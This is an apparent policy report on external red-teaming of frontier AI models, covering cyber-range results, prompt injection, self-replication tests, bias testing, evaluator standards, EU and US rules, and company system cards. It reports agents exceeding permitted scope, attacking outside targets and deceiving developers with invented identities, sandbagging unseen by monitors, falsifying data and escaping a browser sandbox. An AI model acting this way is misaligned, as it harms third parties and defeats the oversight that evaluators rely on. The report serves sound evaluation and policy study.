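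The completion rates rose within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though UK AISI later put the figure at 3. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 attempts. These figures may understate what the models could do, because UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at the cap.

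The Last Ones is an easy target in other respects. The attacker starts with network access, and there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own, but could not say how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

UK AISI then built harder ranges to find out. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The models had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for a fictional company's research network. They received only this objective, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra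 was 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The run counts for Zero Energy in the table below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
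| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11, plus one run that an infrastructure fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The perfect scores should be read with some caution. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, although they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results were no proof that AI could reliably compromise "any hardened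 organization today". But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was more reserved. Irregular found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. UK AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but the two findings need not conflict, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Together they are strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can break into moderately protected networks. How these models would do against alert human defenders is still unknown.

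### Tool use and physical systems

Once developers connect a model to email, a web browser or a payment service, its mistakes take effect directly, whereas a chatbot that only writes text depends on a person to act on what it writes. The list specifically includes "the capacity to control physical systems", which could mean factory equipment or a power supply.

Harm could happen in two ways. An outsider might hijack the model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. For instance, an email might contain an instruction for a model sorting the user's inbox to forward the other messages to a stranger. The model might also exceed its instructions on its own, by deleting files or entering systems that nobody asked it to touch.

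To test for prompt injection, developers plant hostile instructions in material the model will read and count how often it ignores them and continues its task. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a resistance rate of 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Successful attacks therefore fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480, but an attacker who can plant thousands of messages may need only one to work. OpenAI also generated the test attacks with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and trained Astra to resist attacks generated the same way. Astra may have scored well partly because it had trained on similar attacks, and a human attacker with a new idea could do better. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, ran a separate evaluation for OpenAI.

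UK AISI's closest test for physical systems is "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. UK AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation made up of ordinary office computers. A month later, the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no real machinery and no operators who might notice something odd and intervene.

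The clearest evidence of agents exceeding their instructions came from tests that went wrong. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. OpenAI separately gives figures for a UK AISI evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, whose prompt put certain systems out of bounds. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another developer.

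UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September. Nineteen events provide little evidence about how often agents misbehave in everyday use, but they show that testing tool use can itself be hazardous. The pledge doesn't address how to run such tests safely.

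### Self-replication

A company can normally stop a misbehaving model by switching it off, but this would not work if the model had copied itself onto computers the company did not control. To avoid shutdown this way, a model would need to obtain its own weights, gain access to computing power, install itself there, and keep running while people tried to remove it.

ARC Evals ran an early test of self-replication on GPT-4 before the model's release. UK AISI has since developed RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that test the component skills separately. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI runs the tests in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulates outside services such as payment processors.

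The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on other machines and stay there.

RepliBench is more informative when a model fails than when it succeeds. A model that cannot perform the component tasks probably cannot replicate, and a developer can use that as an argument for safety. UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes every component could replicate from start to finish. The actions have to work in sequence, so a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages and no retries would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real attempt would also have to remain undetected and get past real services, which are harder to fool than the simulated ones. UK AISI judged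 in the *Trends Report* that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

More recent experiments come closer to testing the whole sequence. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers work that Anthropic described on 12 October 2026. Anthropic tested whether models could find poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them, and keep spreading. Small models, with under 30 billion weights, could perform individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

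Anthropic warned that small models might manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This is an extrapolation, and the removed security steps may be the difficult ones. Even so, the results make ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 less reassuring than they once were. Evaluators can still reasonably doubt whether a model could replicate against real defences, and whether it would try without being told to.

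### Bias and discrimination

The last item on the list is "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". These harms can come from ordinary use by people with no bad intentions. An employer who asks a model to rank job applicants may reject qualified people because of their sex or ethnicity. A small bias, repeated over millions of decisions, could affect more people than a dramatic failure. It is also hard to notice, because each decision may look reasonable by itself.

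A common way to test for bias is to change only one personal detail. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 job applications of equal quality, half under men's names and half under women's. If the model recommends 310 of the 500 men and 280 of the 500 women, the rates are 62% and 56%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, so the tester would want more applications before drawing a conclusion. Another test uses short stories that leave out a fact. For example, an older and a younger colleague try a new program and one of them struggles, but the story doesn't say which. If the model regularly names the older colleague when asked who struggled, it is relying on a stereotype.

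Developers more often describe tests for hateful content, which don't measure bias in a model's decisions. A model could refuse every request for a racist joke and still recommend fewer Black applicants for interview. In OpenAI's tests of harmful requests that combine text and images, Astra generally responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

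Results on bias also generalize poorly. A model that treats men's and women's applications alike in English may not do so in Hindi, or when it assesses loans. There is also no agreed gap above which a model counts as discriminatory, and the pledge's phrase "significant attention" does not set one. A company could test one kind of decision in one language and truthfully say it had tested for bias.

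The words "such as" allow for other social harms. UK AISI found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and OpenAI now tests whether its models encourage emotional reliance in users under 18. Both topics would fit under societal risks, although few people were thinking about them in July 2023.

### Risks missing from the list

By 2026, developers and governments were testing for several dangers that the five items do not mention. One is deception, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. If a model sandbags, its failures on biology, cyberattack or self-replication tests are no longer evidence that it is safe. Researchers test for this by instructing a model to underperform and checking whether their monitoring detects it.

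OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag on instruction without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. UK AISI had found that none of the models in the *Trends Report* sandbagged without being told to, but its detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a harder task. The known cases show that models can deceive testers, but not how often they would do so without being told to. That is harder to determine when models recognize that they are being tested.

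The text also omits the automation of AI research. If models could do most of the work of building their successors, capabilities might advance faster than anyone could test them. UK AISI tests models on simplified research tasks and on software tasks more generally. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The software results are indirect evidence, because research also involves choosing a question and judging whether a result is sound.

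The list also leaves out mass persuasion, the use of models to shift many people's opinions at once. Experimenters can measure this by asking people's views before and after they talk with a model, and comparing the results with those of a group that didn't. UK AISI treats persuasion as one of three areas critical to security, alongside cyber and the combined field of chemistry and biology, and reports that models are becoming more persuasive. Opinions that shift in an experiment may shift back within weeks, or when the other side uses a model too.

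The pledge's heading is broad enough to cover persuasion, deception and automated research. It lists misuse, societal risks and national security only as examples, and ends with biology, cyber and "other safety areas". Persuasion fits most easily, because it can be both a form of misuse and a societal risk. Deception and automated research have to fit under "other safety areas", which could grammatically be just another example of a national security concern. A company could argue that a model cheating on its tests is a technical problem rather than a national security concern, but this would be a strained reading of a document about safety.

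Even on the generous reading, the heading sets no level of testing for unlisted areas. Companies promised "significant attention" only to the five listed items, and of the three omitted risks, only persuasion could plausibly fall under one of them, as a societal risk. A company could therefore release a model in 2026 without testing whether it deceives its evaluators or can automate AI research, and still have given every listed area the attention it promised.

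## How later standards, laws and agreements specify outside testing

The pledge leaves companies to decide who their outside testers are, how much access and time those testers get, and how much anyone publishes. Since 2025, evaluation organisations, the European Union and several US states have specified some of these details. The most detailed texts are voluntary, and the binding US laws are mostly about disclosure.

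### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must be able to query the model in open-ended ways and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to repeat and adapt their tests, enough time for a thorough assessment, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Two consultants testing a model for three days through an ordinary chat window would struggle to meet these conditions, though their work could satisfy much of the 2023 pledge.

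SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

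SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. It also goes further than AEF-1 by keeping some test tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the tasks SecureBio shares than on the private ones, the developer may have trained it on the shared tasks.

AEF-1 also includes checks for conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these checks are full of loopholes. He objects that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they are testing owns part of their organisation, but AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and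 starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

The example is contrived, and the loophole's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because even an honest evaluator with no shares or relatives at a company may want to be invited back, and disclosure reveals this pressure without removing it.

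Changing who pays would remove some of the pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the initial money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating the payer from the evaluator as a central problem. With a common fund, each developer would still control access to its own models.

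AEF-1 also does not help an evaluator to whom no developer will give access. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes an evaluator with enough access to assess. In three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, they found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise in 2025, but they found no record of it running a model. An institute in that position may help shape the questions but be unable to repeat the test or check the answers.

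In September 2026, after several companies had called for embedding outside evaluators in their operations, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to choose organisations that they do not own or govern and with which they do no other significant commercial business. It also asks them to embed several such organisations and let these organisations report where their conclusions differ. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before the work starts, so that a developer cannot restrict access once an evaluator finds something worrying, but it acknowledges that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need.

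### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but does not require outsiders to do any of it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies that outsiders must do some of the testing. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that chose not to sign the Code, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

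Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if, on that risk, the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

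These exceptions give a company some room to avoid outside testing, particularly in fields with few qualified evaluators, but it has to give the European Commission's AI Office a justification for using them. The pledge does not require a company to explain its choices to anyone. The systemic risks in the Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Compared with the pledge's list, the Code adds nuclear weapons and manipulation but leaves out bias.

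To qualify, external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These criteria are much more specific than the pledge's "independent domain experts", though they deal more with competence than with independence. The AI Office held a workshop on competence and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

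The Code also treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. In practice, developers have often given outsiders only about a week. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the developer may change the model so much over four weeks that the testers' version differs from the released one. ARC Evals had this problem with GPT-4. A further short test of the final version would help, but the 20-day figure doesn't guarantee one.

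Evaluators may not want a company to see their prompts, since it could use them to train the model to pass the tests. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. In a pilot project covered in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If such technical barriers work, evaluators no longer have to rely on the company's assurance that it isn't looking at their prompts.

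The Code is weaker on publication. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including its external evaluations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Code does protect testers who study a model after its release and want to publish on their own. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them for their findings, provided the testers follow certain rules, such as the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

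The Commission can also test models itself. The AI Act lets it request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In comments on a draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that the draft would extend this access to model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. No outside tester can demand such access under the pledge, but a regulator could use it to look for dangers that ordinary prompting would miss.

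### Three levels of access

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without listing what that includes. Charnock and colleagues try to make the term concrete by dividing access into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time. They think Access Level 1 is the minimum the Code allows for frontier models, and consider it suitable for minor updates to an existing model or for new models that pose little systemic risk.

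| Aspect | What testers receive at Access Level 1 |
|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; the ability to switch safety filters on and off |
| Training | Topics and sources that the developer excluded; topics it included that have both harmless and harmful uses; the subjects of fine-tuning and safety training; a document describing the model's intended behaviour |
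| Deployment | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); the tools and permissions the model will have |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict, and about the methods used to bring out the model's abilities |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards; how the filters and monitors work and how well they perform |
| Time | At least 20 business days |

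Level 1 is "black-box" access, meaning testers see what goes into the model and what comes out, but not the calculations in between. It still allows far more than a chat window does, since testers can run the model with its filters on and off and compare the results. The model's written reasoning can also help them tell whether it failed at a task or declined to do it.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that no one can try every prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries the prompt 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A model's output comes from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, so a tester who can see these probabilities can directly calculate how likely a particular answer is.

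Access Level 2 gives testers these probabilities and the safety filters' responses, and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4. At Level 3, testers can inspect and alter the model's internal states. They also receive the company's full test reports and transcripts, and have more than 20 business days to test. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer Level 2 with little security risk, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried Level 3's full access on a closed model.

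Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters may learn how to defeat them, and output probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers this access through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. This addresses much of the concern about theft, though a tester could still misuse what they learned.

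The levels are most useful as a vocabulary, since "Level 1 access" would tell readers much more than "external red-teaming". They are a less certain account of what EU rules require, because they rest partly on inference and the Code can be read in other ways. Charnock and colleagues are also inconsistent about time. They give Level 1 testers at least 20 business days but say these testers have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. Elsewhere, they describe being able to do so as the benefit of a 20-day period.

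### US state laws and the 2026 accord

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and their safeguards against those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent third-party evaluators were involved.

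A developer could therefore comply by reporting that no outsider had taken part. But SB 53 also requires it to follow its own framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every major model, breaking that promise violates the law. A specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

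New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, similarly relies on published frameworks and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further. According to MINT Research, from 1 January 2028 it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries. Because a compliance audit need not involve attacking the model, Illinois will require annual outside scrutiny, but not necessarily external red-teaming.

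The table compares the pledge with the texts that say most about outside testing.

| Text | Who tests | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | "Independent domain experts" | Not specified | Not specified | Company discloses its procedures |
| AEF-1 | Third parties that meet its conditions on conflicts of interest and control of their own analysis | At least open-ended queries | Sufficient for a thorough assessment | Evaluators describe methods and results, with sensitive details removed |
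| EU Code | Qualified external evaluators, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" to the risk and method | At least 20 business days in most cases | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| SB 53 | Company decides whether to use third parties | Not specified | Not specified | Summaries of results and of third-party involvement |

The main new federal text is again voluntary, an accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. All of these companies except SpaceXAI had made the 2023 pledge. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The 2023 pledge concerns models or systems, whereas a signatory could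 meet the accord's promise by having an auditor review its procedures, with no one attacking a model. However, the accord extends outside scrutiny to the company's conduct, which red-teaming a model would not reveal.

### Whether the pledge has expired

The companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations, or whether one commitment could lapse before the others.

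The strongest argument that the pledge has expired rests on the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and include a binding duty of adversarial testing. Most of the large signatories sell models in Europe and cannot easily test the European version of a model while leaving the American one untested. In the United States, SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and explicitly addresses third-party assessment. The pledge's expiry clause refers to the same "issues", not the same duties, so on this reading a law could replace the pledge even if it required less.

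However, the companies made their promises to the US government, and White House officials presented the pledge as a bridge to American regulation. No federal regulation has followed. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and NPR took the 2026 accord as a sign that there would be no government regulation for now. The state laws leave large gaps. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing and isn't aimed at bias, and its revenue threshold probably excludes some of the smaller signatories. The RAISE Act and the Illinois audit requirements are not yet in force.

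The second case is stronger for external red-teaming. The AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it, and the Code, which adds outside testers, is optional. Companies have also promised outside scrutiny in the 2026 accord and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, which include external evaluations according to Charnock and colleagues, but these promises are voluntary too. If the pledge lapsed now, no binding duty to use independent experts would replace it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a bridge. The argument for expiry is much better for internal red-teaming of the most capable models, because the AI Act already requires it of anyone selling them in Europe.

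No one can enforce the pledge, so its effect depends largely on whether companies still consider themselves bound by it. In March 2025, after references to the commitments had disappeared from its website, Anthropic said it remained committed to them. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 applied at the time, so the statement does not show whether Anthropic thinks those laws have since replaced the pledge.

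## What the companies report about their own red-teaming

The public learns about red-teaming mainly from the companies' own accounts. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, a technical report on five models that produce text, images or video, Amazon (2025) writes that it works with outside red-teamers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House".

### Amazon's outside testers

Amazon names four outside testers, which it chose for their standing in the industry, their work with other AI developers and their contributions to emerging standards. These are good reasons to think the testers were competent. But Amazon doesn't discuss what it paid them or whether they were free to publish, so readers learn little about their independence.

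ActiveFence, an online safety company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. It designed some to produce harmful content, such as hate speech, extremism and political misinformation, and others to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information from it.

For biology, Amazon used a team at the consultancy Deloitte that was formerly a separate firm, Gryphon Scientific. The team asked the model 30 questions about science that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. It judged the answers for accuracy and for how useful they would be to someone with harmful intentions, then probed further wherever the first answer looked worrying.

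The Gomes Group, a chemistry research group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran two manual exercises, one on buying chemicals and one on having them mixed remotely. Both explored "aggregation attacks", which presumably means assembling something dangerous from steps that look harmless individually. The group also ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents. Another 1,810 prompts, five per chemical, covered the standard US hazard ratings of 362 common chemicals. This test measures ordinary safety knowledge, so a high score would be reassuring.

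Nemesys Insights, which assesses national security risks, tested radiological and nuclear threats. In one scenario, a violent non-state group acquired and used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal. In the other, such a group acquired highly enriched uranium and moved it across borders. Eight experts, in two teams, built and refined plans over six hours. Nemesys then used a set of prompts and ran uplift studies. The uranium scenario went beyond the pledge's list of risks, which omits nuclear weapons.

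Amazon gives almost no results from this work. It says that accuracy on the hazard ratings was consistent between single questions and longer conversations, but not what the accuracy was. It doesn't report how many of ActiveFence's prompts succeeded or how many of Deloitte's 30 questions drew a dangerous answer. It also doesn't say whether one of the Nemesys teams worked without the model, which readers need to know to judge uplift. With only eight participants, the planning exercise could have revealed an obvious advantage but probably not a modest one.

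Amazon also leaves out which of the five models each group tested and whether the filters were on. It has good reason to keep the weapons prompts secret, but it is harder to see how knowing that, say, three of 30 answers were dangerous would help an attacker. The security argument for secrecy is weaker still for hate speech.

Amazon gives precise figures elsewhere in the same report. Its Nova Pro model scored 94.8% on a test of school mathematics, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, and human judges preferred its image generator to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 54.5% of comparisons. Customers can therefore compare Nova with its competitors on mathematics and image quality, but not on how readily it helps with making a biological weapon.

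### From threat model to retest

Amazon gives more detail about its own staff's red-teaming, which follows a cycle. Staff start with a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and what would count as a failure. Amazon turned eight broad principles, including safety, fairness and privacy, into detailed design objectives. For security, it considered both the developers who build products on its models and the people who use those products. It grouped the dangers into categories such as theft of sensitive data, unauthorised actions, service disruption and malicious content.

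Trained analysts and subject specialists then write attack prompts. They vary the language, structure or medium of each prompt, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply when the request is made in another language or hidden in an innocent-looking picture. Amazon's team developed more than 300 such techniques and tried them individually and in combination. It assessed how well each variation worked, how likely it was to succeed and whether it was new to that version of the model.

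People can write only so many prompts, so Amazon also uses an automated attacker called FLIRT. Staff identify "seed" prompts that are likely to cause a violation, and a separate language model writes new prompts in the same style. If eight of 100 new prompts get a prohibited answer, those eight become examples for the next round. This quickly produces many variations of known attacks, but because each round builds on earlier successes, it may miss an attack that looks nothing like the seeds. Amazon also uses FLIRT to find harmless requests that the tested model wrongly refuses.

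Amazon says little about how it grades the answers, but the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on the grading. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, which it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, which matches the consensus of experts, as a warning sign. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, so the same transcripts could support either a reassuring or an alarming conclusion. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher, more cautious one.

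To fix a weakness, Amazon gathers examples similar to the successful attack and adds them to the model's later training. It also runs separate filters on users' prompts and the model's answers, which let it respond to a new threat faster than retraining would. It adds the red team's findings to its private test sets to check whether later versions fail in the same way.

A model can pass such a retest by learning to recognise the particular attacks it failed before. OpenAI tries to detect this by holding back one of its automated attackers during training and using it to write half the prompts in some of its tests for jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals). In other tests, the attacker reads Astra's answers and adjusts its approach over several messages. Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Even a model that resists 99% of attacks would withstand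 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

OpenAI's internal experts also supervised much longer tests, in which Astra attacked widely used software on its own. They could stop unsafe behaviour and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to find a way to run its own code outside a web browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realised that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

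### The September 2026 system cards

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. OpenAI's testers included Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

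The table compares the two models with Amazon's Nova. "Not stated" means the company does not give that detail where it describes the testers' work.

| | Amazon Nova | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside testers** | ActiveFence, Deloitte, Gomes Group, Nemesys | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | METR and Frontier Design, among others |
| **Risks tested** | Harmful content, security, biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats | Deception and sabotage, exceeding instructions, evading monitoring, biology, cyber, prompt injection | Faster AI research (METR) |
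| **Model version** | Not stated | Near-final (Apollo); several pre-release versions, with and without safeguards (SecureBio); safeguards on (Gray Swan) | Pre-release (METR) |
| **Time** | Six-hour planning cycle (Nemesys); otherwise not stated | Three days (Apollo); "limited" for monitoring tests (UK AISI); not stated for SecureBio or Gray Swan | 10 business days (METR) |
| **Results** | No scores | Scores from all five testers | Consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion on AI research |
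| **Effect on release** | Feedback used during development; specific changes not stated | Stronger cyber safeguards, after internal and external tests | Stricter protection against jailbreaks, because of the model's capabilities |

OpenAI's reporting differs most clearly from Amazon's in biology. SecureBio tested a version of Astra that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and two versions with safeguards. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on another test about human pathogens. OpenAI published these scores without the questions, so Amazon could presumably have done the same with Deloitte's scores.

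The longer cards also show why the length of testing matters. Apollo had three days with Astra, including two days of high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. OpenAI published Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

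METR had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5, half the period that the EU Code considers appropriate for most systemic risks. According to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026), METR was not paid for the work and focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's safety thresholds or to judge the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary in the system card and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it.

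Outside tests can also find problems that a company's own tests miss. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested models on extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at its highest reasoning setting without its normal safeguards, attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

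UK AISI tested for the same danger differently, by simulating difficult cyber evaluations in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for an unrelated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

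Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on the real internet. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's zero would have thought too well of Astra. OpenAI cautions that its test involved only two planted targets and is weak evidence about other situations.

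The two companies have also reported outside testing of other recent models. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers external red-teaming campaigns and UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on its cyber ranges. These examples suggest that outside testing is now a regular part of major releases at both companies, as the pledge requires, but they don't show that it happens every time or covers every listed risk.

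### Why the figures are hard to compare

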